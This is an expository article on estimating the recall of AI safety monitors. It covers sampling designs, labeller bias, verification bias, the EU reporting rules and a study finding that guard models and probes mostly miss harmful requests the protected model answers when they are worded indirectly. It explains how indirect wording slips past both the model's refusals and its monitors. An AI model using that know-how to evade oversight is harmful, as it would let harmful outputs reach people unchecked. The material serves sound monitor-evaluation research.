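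Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a formula for the variance of estimated recall when an operator labels a random sample of all traffic, flagged or not. The variance is about R(1 − R)/(Nε), where R is recall, N is the number of labels and ε is the prevalence of harmful cases. The denominator is Nε because only the harmful cases in the sample help estimate recall. To estimate a recall of 80% to within 5 points, the operator needs about 246 harmful cases, which takes about 2,460 labels at a prevalence of 10% and 246,000 at 0.1%. The variance formula for estimated accuracy doesn't include ε, so a few hundred random labels can be enough to estimate accuracy decently but useless for estimating recall.

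### Errors by the labeller

These calculations assume perfect labels. Suppose the labeller recognises every harmful output but wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful. This adds 989 false misses to the 200 real ones among the unflagged outputs, but only 10 false catches to the 800 real ones among the flagged outputs. Estimated recall becomes 810 / (810 + 1,189), or about 40%, although the monitor catches 80% of the harmful outputs.

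| Harmless outputs wrongly marked harmful | Apparent misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 299 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1,189 | 40% |
| 1% | 10,090 | 8% |

More labels cannot fix this. Even if the labeller read all million outputs, the estimate would still be 40%.

An operator could subtract the false misses if it knew the labeller's error rate very precisely. In the example, the labeller marks 0.120% of unflagged outputs as harmful. If the operator assumes an error rate of 0.08%, it is left with about 400 misses and a recall of 67%. If it assumes 0.12%, almost no misses remain. A more practical method is to have a second person check every unflagged output that the first marked as harmful. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 120 of these, and about 20 would be real misses. The check works less well if both people misjudge the same borderline cases, or if they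 apply different label policies.

Labellers overlook some harmful outputs. If they overlook the same share of flagged and unflagged ones, estimated recall doesn't change. But the harmful outputs that the monitor missed are probably subtler than those it caught, so labellers are likely to overlook more of them. Suppose a monitor catches 800 of 1,000 harmful outputs, a recall of 80%. If labellers recognised all 800 catches but only half of the 200 misses, estimated recall would be 89%.

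Knowing the monitor's decision can also influence labellers. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know how a document was coded earlier to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. They argue that nobody can bound the resulting error. Labellers should therefore get flagged and unflagged cases mixed together, without the monitor's verdict or score.

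Even careful labellers can make large errors when the task needs judgment. According to Grossman and Cormack, an expert who read an entire document collection would be expected to reach only about 65% recall and 65% precision if a second expert's labels were treated as correct. The majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. Harmful content may be easier to recognise than relevance to a lawsuit, but a recall estimate always includes some of the labeller's errors.

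### Stratified sampling

An operator can reduce the number of labels needed by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the unflagged outputs into groups called strata, usually by a classifier's score, and samples each group separately. The operator then multiplies the share of misses in each sample by the size of its group and adds up the results to estimate the total number of misses.

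Sampling by group saves labels when the groups are nearly uniform. In the extreme case, described by Kumar and Raj (2016) in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, a classifier is right about everything in one group and wrong about everything in another, so one label per group is enough. In general, the best number of labels for a group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the labels within it, which is √(p(1 − p)) when a fraction p of them are positive.

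Suppose that the 200 misses in the example fall into three strata as shown below, and that the operator again wants the total number of misses to within 20%:

| Stratum | Outputs | Misses | Miss rate | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores just below the threshold | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% | 10,000 |
| Middling scores | 90,000 | 50 | 0.056% | 31,100 |
| Low scores | 889,210 | 30 | 0.0034% | 75,800 |
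| Total | 989,210 | 200 | 0.020% | 116,900 |

Stratification reduces the number of labels from 321,000 to about 117,000. Nearly two thirds of the remaining labels are for low-scoring outputs, where reviewers would expect to find only two or three misses. An operator who skipped this stratum would count 170 misses and estimate recall at 82%, which is close to the true value. But if the monitor gives low scores to a type of harm that it does not recognise, the skipped stratum could contain many more misses, and the operator would not know.

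Wei and colleagues explain that a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it, because people still decide every label. The best allocation depends on the miss rates, which are unknown at the start, so Kumar and Raj suggest first labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum and using it to allocate the remaining labels. When misses are very rare, the pilot will often contain none, and the allocation formula would then assign no further labels to that stratum. Wei and colleagues prevent this by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative case to each pilot.

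### A keyword filter, Reddit and the EU's accuracy rule

Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated content moderation. The Act does not define accuracy, so a company could choose the metric that makes it look best. They argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall. A platform with low precision is removing lawful speech, and one with low recall is leaving harmful speech up.

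High accuracy can hide poor recall, as a test of a simple keyword filter shows. The filter removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. On about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which annotators had labelled toxic, it removed 57,000 with a precision of 58%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%. A filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of 94%.

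Wei and colleagues then treated the comments as unlabeled, revealed the labels one at a time, and counted how many they needed to estimate recall. Of the comments that the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic. Estimating this share to within 20% of its true value gives a recall between 28.9% and 37.9%, and takes about 2,250 random labels by the formula above. For the stratified estimate, the researchers fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to score comments for toxicity, and grouped the comments by score.

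The best versions saved up to half of the labels, and the worst were no better than random sampling. Groups of equal size worked better than equal ranges of scores, and using a pilot sample to divide the labels among groups worked better than giving each group the same number. With too many groups, the pilot used more labels than necessary. The saving doesn't count the labels used to train the scoring model, which came from a balanced selection of 100,000 labelled comments. An operator that already has a suitable classifier would not need these extra labels.

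Next they estimated how many personal attacks Reddit's moderators remove, using comments from six forums in December 2022. This test was more realistic because their scoring model came from a different forum. They labelled 400 visible comments per forum, 50 from each of eight groups. Because Reddit's records of removed comments are incomplete, they assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack, so the recall figures are upper limits.

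| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall at most | Labels to be within 20%: random | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
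| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

Stratification saved 15% to 42% of the labels, less than in the simulation. The figure for r/legaladvice is probably much too high because its moderators remove many comments for being off topic.

The confidence intervals in the study also look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, Wei and colleagues report a recall between 81.4% and 86.0%. But a rate of 1.5% in 400 labels means only six attacks. An exact interval for 6 in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, which puts recall between 70% and 93%. Stratification would narrow this range a little, but not to the roughly five points reported. The difference between r/politics and r/legaladvice is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but the order of the forums in between is uncertain.

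When Wei and colleagues wrote, a draft reporting template included only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final template, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), has applied since 1 July 2025 and is closer to what they wanted. Services must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and describe how they calculated the figures.

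Companies that follow the template report recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the content that the system failed to remove. A company that looked only at removed content would always find a recall of 100%. The template also doesn't specify which content to sample, how many labels to collect, or whether to give a confidence interval, so two companies could follow it and publish recall figures that aren't comparable.

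### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the operator gives each output its own chance of selection, which is higher for outputs that are more likely to be misses. To correct for the uneven selection, the operator counts each miss in the sample as one divided by the expected number of times that output would be drawn. A miss expected to be drawn 0.5 times counts as two misses, and a miss expected to be drawn 1/200 times counts as 200. The estimated number of misses is correct on average as long as every output has some chance of selection.

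*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai et al., 2021) gives the best sampling probabilities for estimating F-scores, a family of metrics that includes recall. For recall, an output's chance of being sampled should be proportional to √p × R if the monitor did not flag it and √p × (1 − R) if it did, where p is the probability that the output is harmful and R is the monitor's recall. If recall is 80%, an unflagged output should be four times as likely to be sampled as a flagged one that is equally likely to be harmful.

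But the operator knows neither R nor the probabilities. A monitor's scores are often poorly calibrated, so the share of outputs scored 0.9 that are harmful may not be 90%. Poms and colleagues work in rounds. They label a small batch, use it to convert scores into better probabilities, use those probabilities to choose the next batch, and update the estimate. For image classifiers and categories that made up 0.1% of the data or less, their method estimated F1 as accurately as competing methods that used up to ten times as many labels. Marchant and Rubinstein also adjust each item's chance of being selected after each batch, and their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests.

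These savings depend on the scores being informative about misses. Suppose the operator in the million-output example has about 9,900 labels and gives each of the 10,000 outputs just below the threshold an expected 0.5 draws, and each of the others 1/200. If the misses are distributed as in the table of strata, reviewers will find about 60 of the 120 misses near the threshold, and each of these counts as two. They have a 67% chance of finding none of the other 80, in which case estimated recall is about 87%. If they find one, it counts as 200 misses and estimated recall is 71%, 16 points lower than if they find none.

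Poms and colleagues reduce this noise by sampling only from a pool of the highest-scoring items, a few times as large as the set the classifier flagged. They acknowledge that this can undercount misses, but accept the small bias because the estimate varies much less. This is riskier for a safety monitor, because someone who disguises a harmful request is trying to get a low score. The worst misses may therefore be the ones left out of the pool.

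In stratified importance sampling, the operator divides the cases into strata and samples the more suspicious cases within each stratum at a higher rate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, adapt this method for deployed classifiers. It suits a company that sends cases to labellers in a single batch, because it doesn't need labels from earlier rounds. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, which guarantees some coverage of cases that look safe from their scores.

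They compared it with simple random sampling on six datasets. The numbers below are the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method, so 2 means that random sampling would need about twice as many labels to match the method's error.

| Dataset and number of labels | Stratified only | Importance only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
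| Breast cancer, 50 | – | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits), 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10), 750 | – | 1.62 | 1.59 |

The combined method did best on MNIST, a second set of handwritten digits, where the error was about nine times smaller with 100 labels. In the breast cancer data, the scores were so misleading that importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, and adding strata corrected this. On two datasets, importance sampling alone did better than the combined method. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that neither importance sampling nor stratification always helps, and that the combination can underperform when the scores are badly wrong or the strata are uninformative.

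Their experiments estimate a classifier's overall error rate, not its recall. The method can also be applied to misses among unflagged outputs, but the lowest error rate they tested was 0.44%, more than 20 times the miss rate in the million-output example. The results make the method a sensible choice for an operator with one batch of labels, but they don't show how much it would save at miss rates as low as the example's.

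### Labelling only what the monitor flagged

Many operators already have labels for flagged cases, because reviewers check them before taking action. Recall calculated from those labels alone is always 100%, because they include no missed cases. Adding a few unflagged cases found in other ways makes the figure more believable, but it can still be badly wrong.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive examination only for patients with an abnormal screening result, so they rarely find the disease in people the test missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal results, doctors biopsy 75 and find cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal results, they biopsy 40 and find cancer in 5. Among biopsied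 patients alone, sensitivity (recall) is 50 / 55, or 91%.

The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes introduced in 1983, scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size. Suppose 100 patients have abnormal test results and 75 of them get biopsies. If 50 of those biopsies find cancer, about 67 of the 100 patients have it. If 400 patients have normal results and 5 of 40 biopsies find cancer, about 50 of the 400 have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%.

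Researchers overlooked verification bias for a long time. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The corrected estimate is unstable when it is based on few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%.

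The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to do a biopsy does not depend on whether they are ill. User reports break this assumption. Suppose reviewers in the million-output example label every flagged output and 1,000 unflagged outputs that users complained about, and find 20 misses among the complaints. Without correction, estimated recall is 800 / 820, or 98%. Scaling up 20 in 1,000 to all unflagged outputs gives almost 19,800 misses and an estimated recall of 4%. The true recall is 80%. Complaints are useful for finding types of harm that the monitor misses, but estimating how common those harms are requires a sample with known selection probabilities.

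Precision is less vulnerable than recall to bias from selective verification. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values, which include precision, remain unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination.

A company that uses a chain of filters can also overestimate recall if it samples only the cases that the first filter passed on, because the sample leaves out everything that filter missed. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, followed by a classifier with 80% and human review with 75%. Together, the three stages find only 42% of the relevant documents, but a test of the classifier alone would show 80% recall.

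### Lawyers who thought they had found three quarters

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, showed how badly people can misjudge a system's recall when they see only what it found. They studied almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. IBM's search software, STAIRS, could find any document containing chosen words or combinations of words.

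Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches and sent the results to the lawyers, who judged each document and could ask for further searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Work on each request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied the searches had reached that level.

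Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the requests. Average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%, and recall on individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The lawyers had seen mostly relevant documents and had not seen the ones the searches did not retrieve. The searches failed largely because people could not predict all the words that relevant documents would contain.

Blair and Maron faced the same problem of rarity as a monitor's operator when they looked for missed documents. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have been too imprecise. They instead took random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they believed were rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their own results. Any relevant documents in the other parts went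 uncounted, so the recall figures are upper limits. This strengthens the finding that recall was low, since true recall could be no higher than the estimated 20%. An operator could not use the same method to show that its monitor's recall was high.

The study covers one lawsuit, two lawyers and a keyword system far cruder than a modern monitor, so its 20% figure is not evidence of how well monitors perform. But the lawyers' mistake is easy to repeat, because reviewers who mostly check flagged outputs get a good sense of precision but see almost none of the misses.

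### Small test sets

Benchmarks avoid the search for misses, because every case already has a label. The number of harmful cases then limits how precisely they can measure recall. These are exact 95% confidence intervals:

| Harmful cases caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 52% to 98% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |
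| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

A test set may have thousands of cases but only a dozen for a particular type of harm. A monitor that catches all twelve could still miss a quarter of such cases in use.

When two monitors are tested on the same cases, the cases on which they disagree are the best evidence of a difference. Suppose one monitor catches 80 of 100 cases and the other catches 85. If the second catches 15 cases that the first misses, and misses 10 that the first catches, the difference could easily be chance. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

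The intervals also assume that the cases are independent. A hundred harmful prompts written from ten templates may give little more information than ten prompts, since a monitor that recognises one version of a template will probably recognise the others. The same applies to chunks from one conversation. Testers can allow for this by resampling whole templates or conversations when they calculate an interval.

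A small benign pool adds another kind of noise. If a threshold is set to flag 1% of the pool, its true false-positive rate depends on which harmless cases the pool contains. The last column below assumes that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that recall is 80% when the true false-positive rate is exactly 1%.

| Harmless cases in the pool | Allowed above the threshold | True false-positive rate (95% range) | True recall at that threshold |
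|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.24% to 5.5% | 64% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% | 73% to 86% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.82% to 1.2% | 78% to 82% |

If testers use 100 harmless cases to set a monitor's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the same monitor could have a recall of 64% or 94%, even if the test set had unlimited harmful cases. The confidence interval they usually report for recall covers only the noise from the harmful cases. To include the noise from the harmless cases, they can resample both sets and reset the threshold each time.

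The correction by Schirmer and colleagues limits only the average false positive rate, so the rate in any single test can still exceed 1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the tester can allow at most 4 false positives among 1,000 harmless cases. With fewer than 299 harmless cases, even a threshold that flags none of them cannot provide that confidence.

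## Experiment: recall on requests the model answers and on requests it refuses

Recall weights every harmful request equally, whether or not the protected model would have answered it. But flagging a request the model would refuse anyway doesn't prevent a harmful answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore argues that testers should also measure recall on only the requests the model answers. All seven monitors tested had lower recall on the requests the model answered than on those it refused.

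### Splitting recall in two

Suppose the model answers a share a of all harmful requests and refuses the rest. The monitor has a recall of Rₐ on the answered requests and Rᵣ on the refused ones. Overall recall is the weighted average:

R = a × Rₐ + (1 − a) × Rᵣ

If the operator blocks every flagged request, harm gets through only when the model would answer a request and the monitor misses it. Out of H harmful requests, the number that get through is

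H × a × (1 − Rₐ)

Recall on refused requests usually dominates the first formula but does not appear in the second. The model in Karne's study answered 9.3% of the requests when they were worded as in the original test sets. A monitor that caught all the answered requests and no others would therefore stop all the harm with a recall of only 9.3%, whereas one that caught only refused requests could reach a recall of 90.7% without preventing any.

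Measuring recall separately on answered and refused requests matters when the monitor also tends to miss the requests that the model answers despite its training. If the monitor were equally good on both groups, overall recall would be enough.

The same confusion can arise when testers credit a guardrail with every refusal by the system it protects. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's. They found that the guardrail's share of refusals ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the test setting.

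### How the study worked

Karne used 647 harmful requests from three public test sets: 286 from StrongREJECT, 193 from Aegis 2.0 and 168 from HarmBench. Each request has an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, which differ in how plainly they state the aim. One of the three is the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two language models checked that all three versions ask for the same thing. Two people checked a sample of 100 requests and agreed in 97% and 100% of cases. They usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit but often rated the direct version more explicit than the blunt one, so the difference between those two is less certain.

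The protected model was Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne collected eight responses to each version of each request and used a language model to classify each response as complying, refusing or deflecting. A request counts as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. Human annotators often labeled responses as complying when the language model had labeled them as deflecting, so the true number of answered requests is probably somewhat higher.

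Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in their indirect version, 71 in their direct version and 12 in their blunt version. Flipped requests are the 344 that it refused when the wording was blunt but answered when the wording was softer.

Graders compared each answer with the original request to check whether the indirect version was just a milder request that the model was right to answer. For 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%), two automatic graders agreed that Gemma had given at least one harmful answer. Human annotators also judged almost every answer in a sample of 200 to be harmful.

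Four of the monitors were guard models that read the text of the request: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Two were activation probes on Gemma. The seventh, Latent Guard, also used Gemma's activations, and scored each request by whether its activations were more similar to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and kept that threshold for all three versions.

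### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

These are the results for the indirect versions, where there are enough answered requests for a good comparison:

| Monitor | AUROC | Overall recall | Recall on refused (307) | Recall on answered (340) | Flipped requests missed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
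| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 6.4 times as often as answered ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard the ratio was 1.1 (confidence interval 1.0 to 1.3), so its recall on indirect requests may have been almost the same for both groups.

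For Llama Guard 3, the percentages correspond to 14 of the 340 answered requests and 81 of the 307 refused ones. The weighted average is

(340 / 647) × 4.1% + (307 / 647) × 26.4% = 2.2% + 12.5% = 14.7%

Llama Guard 3 missed 326 answered requests, which is half of the whole test set. When the same requests were worded bluntly, its recall was 50% on the 12 answered requests and 95% on the 635 refused ones. Refused requests make up 98% of the blunt set, so overall recall is 94%. A tester with only the blunt versions would conclude that Llama Guard 3 works well, but would have learned almost nothing about the requests that the model answers.

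The gap also appears at the other two levels:

| Monitor | Direct, refused (576) | Direct, answered (71) | Blunt, refused (635) | Blunt, answered (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83% | 35% | 95% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard | 91% | 69% | 99% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 78% | 39% | 77% | 42% |
| Linear probe | 84% | 35% | 95% | 58% |
| Attention probe | 97% | 68% | 99% | 75% |
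| Latent Guard | 78% | 28% | 88% | 17% |

When the wording changed from indirect to direct, gpt-oss-safeguard's overall recall rose from 59% to 74%, but its recall on answered requests fell from 55% to 39%. The answered requests differ between the two wordings. Gemma refused most of the direct versions, and the harm in the 71 it still answered was probably hard to recognise in any wording. Recall on answered requests can therefore fall because the model refuses more requests, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

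The gap in recall between refused and answered requests is hard to see from AUROC. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on indirect requests but caught only 21% of the ones the model answered. Like recall, AUROC is a weighted average over the two groups, so even if the probe separated refused requests from harmless prompts perfectly, its AUROC on answered requests would still be about 0.83. The probe scores most answered requests above most harmless prompts, but below the highest-scoring 1% of those prompts.

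### Looser thresholds

If answered requests score just below the threshold, lowering it should catch more of them. The table shows how many of the 344 flipped requests each monitor missed at four false-positive rates, and the ratio of its recall on refused requests to its recall on answered ones at the highest of those rates. The table omits gpt-oss-safeguard because its scores bunch so closely near the maximum that Karne could not set a threshold that gave a false-positive rate of exactly 5% or 10%.

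| Monitor | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | Refused-to-answered ratio at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 294 | 272 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 103 | 85 | 1.2 |
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 80 | 39 | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 160 | 107 | 1.4 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 259 | 130 | 93 | 1.3 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 199 | 170 | 1.7 |

Karne concludes that loosening the threshold does not close the gap. Every ratio does stay above one, but some monitors miss far fewer requests. WildGuard catches 77% of the flipped requests when it is allowed to flag 5% of harmless ones, up from 49% at 1%. No service could block that many harmless requests, but a two-stage system might send them to its second check.

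The results also depend on the benign prompts used to set the thresholds. When Karne set them on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, WildGuard missed 258 flipped requests instead of 177, and the attention probe's ratio of recall on refused requests to recall on answered requests rose from 3.2 to 11.3. The monitors give high scores to more of the harmless prompts in that collection, so a 1% false-positive rate requires higher thresholds.

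### Combining monitors

Operators often run two monitors in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for what gets past two layers. If the monitors' miss rates on the same requests are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

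The second term is zero when the misses are unrelated. In Karne's study, WildGuard missed 177 of the flipped requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153. If their misses were unrelated, they would both have missed about 79 requests. They both missed 108, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34.

Missing 108 requests is still much better than missing 153, but the two monitors together flag 1.8% of harmless prompts, more than either flags alone. With its threshold loosened to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 requests, so adding WildGuard reduced the misses by only eight.

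Karne also raised the thresholds so that each pair combined flagged at most 1% of the harmless prompts. None of the 21 pairs then did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The best pair, again WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 163 harmful prompts. Averaging the two monitors' rankings, instead of flagging a prompt when either monitor flags it, reduced this to 133. This was the only pair for which averaging beat the best single monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184.

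Karne attributes the result to a blind spot that the monitors share, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than unrelated monitors would. But this explains only part of the result, because even with unrelated misses, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, hardly fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Most of the benefit of pairing is lost because two monitors that share a false-positive budget each need a stricter threshold.

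The shared blind spot may look small here because Gemma answered all of the flipped requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the shared failure among safeguards correlates with how hard it is to get a request answered. Comparing only requests that the model answers leaves out some of the variation in that difficulty.

### Explicit wording as a shared cue

Karne proposes that the model and the monitors miss the same requests because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. When a request with the same aim is worded indirectly, the model is less likely to refuse it and the monitors are less likely to flag it.

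Part of the evidence for this comes from the models' activations. Karne averaged Gemma's activations over 100 harmful prompts and over 100 harmless ones, and took the difference as a "harm direction". A request's harm reading is how far its activations lie along this direction, measured in standard deviations of the harmless prompts' readings. At the indirect level, refused requests had an average reading of 3.1 and answered ones 1.2. The flipped requests had readings 3.8 lower in the version Gemma answered than in the blunt version. Readings from Qwen3Guard's activations also fell, by 2.1.

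This could be a mere correlation, so Karne also intervened on Qwen3Guard's activations. Using half of the requests, Karne calculated an "explicitness direction", the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Karne then took the indirect requests in the other half that the model had answered, and added this direction to the guard's activations as it processed them, without changing their text.

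| Amount added, as a share of the average change | Explicitness direction | Same, without its harm component | Explicitness direction from harmless prompts | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| One fifth | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| One half | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| All | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Each percentage is the share of answered requests that the guard flagged. A direction calculated only from harmless prompts was nearly as effective as the original, which suggests that the guard responds to blunt wording itself, as well as to harmful content.

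Karne says this result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The result covers one guard, and removing a single direction may leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations.

Differences in severity could also explain the gap. At any one level of wording, the answered and refused requests are different requests, and Gemma may answer the milder ones, which guards are also less likely to flag. Karne checked this by splitting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by factors of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can still vary within a category, so this doesn't rule out severity as an explanation. But severity can't explain why the same request gets more answers and fewer flags when only its wording changes.

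*Before the Last Token* reports a similar pattern for other activation probes, which had high recall on plainly harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks. People write jailbreaks to get answers from a model that would otherwise refuse, so these misses are also on the requests that are most important to catch.

### Retraining the guard

If guards rely too much on explicit wording, training on requests in several wordings should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect version of 105 of those 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts.

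| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives: indirect harmless prompts | False positives: harmless prompts with a harm word | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
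| As above, with added harm-word prompts and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on harmful requests in three wordings raised recall to 98%, but it then flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed the false positives.

The retrained guard still flagged too many harmless prompts that contain a word associated with harm, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Karne added harmless prompts with such words to the training data and penalized the guard for scoring harmless prompts differently from the original guard. The false-positive rate on this kind of prompt fell from 9.4% to 4.8%, which is still twelve times the original guard's rate.

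A common remedy for such errors, training on safe prompts that look harmful, lowered the guard's recall. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models wrongly refuse. When the guard had trained on the original wordings, this addition cut its recall on answered requests from 42% to 4%. Many of the OR-Bench prompts are indirect, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

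Retraining on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings made the guard better at telling the two apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, the retrained guard caught 89% of the answered requests and flagged 9.4% of the harmless prompts with a harm word. The original guard caught 68% and flagged 11.2%, even at a 10% false-positive rate. However, the same language model wrote the indirect versions for training and for testing, so 89% is probably higher than the guard's recall would be on indirect requests from real users. The gain on the 24 other test sets, from 44% to 55%, is a better guide to how much retraining would help with those requests.

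The increase in false positives varies by guard. When Karne repeated the training on Llama Guard 3, recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 91%, but false positives on harmless prompts with a harm word rose from 1.6% to 30%. With the added prompts and penalty, they rose to 13%.

### How far the result extends

Karne's study measures only the first layer of monitoring, because all seven monitors classified the request before the model responded. Many systems also have a monitor that reads the response, and a harmful answer may be easier to recognise than an indirect question. If this second monitor catches a share Rₒ of the answers to requests that the first monitor missed, the harm that gets through falls to H × a × (1 − Rₐ) × (1 − Rₒ). In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall for prompts, for model outputs and for both together.

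The definition of "answered" also affects the result. A request that Gemma answers once in eight attempts counts the same as one it answers every time. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that it complies at least once in eight attempts. If it complies 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that it refuses all eight times, and the request counts as refused although a persistent user would eventually get an answer. So catching some of the "refused" requests does prevent harm.

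Borderline cases like these are common. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts, sampling 20 responses to each at various temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). A tester could weight each request by how often the model complies with it, instead of sorting requests into two groups. Recall would then be Σqᵢcᵢ / Σqᵢ, where qᵢ is the compliance rate for request i, and cᵢ is 1 if the monitor catches the request and 0 if not. This is the share of harmful answers the monitor would prevent if users sent each request once.

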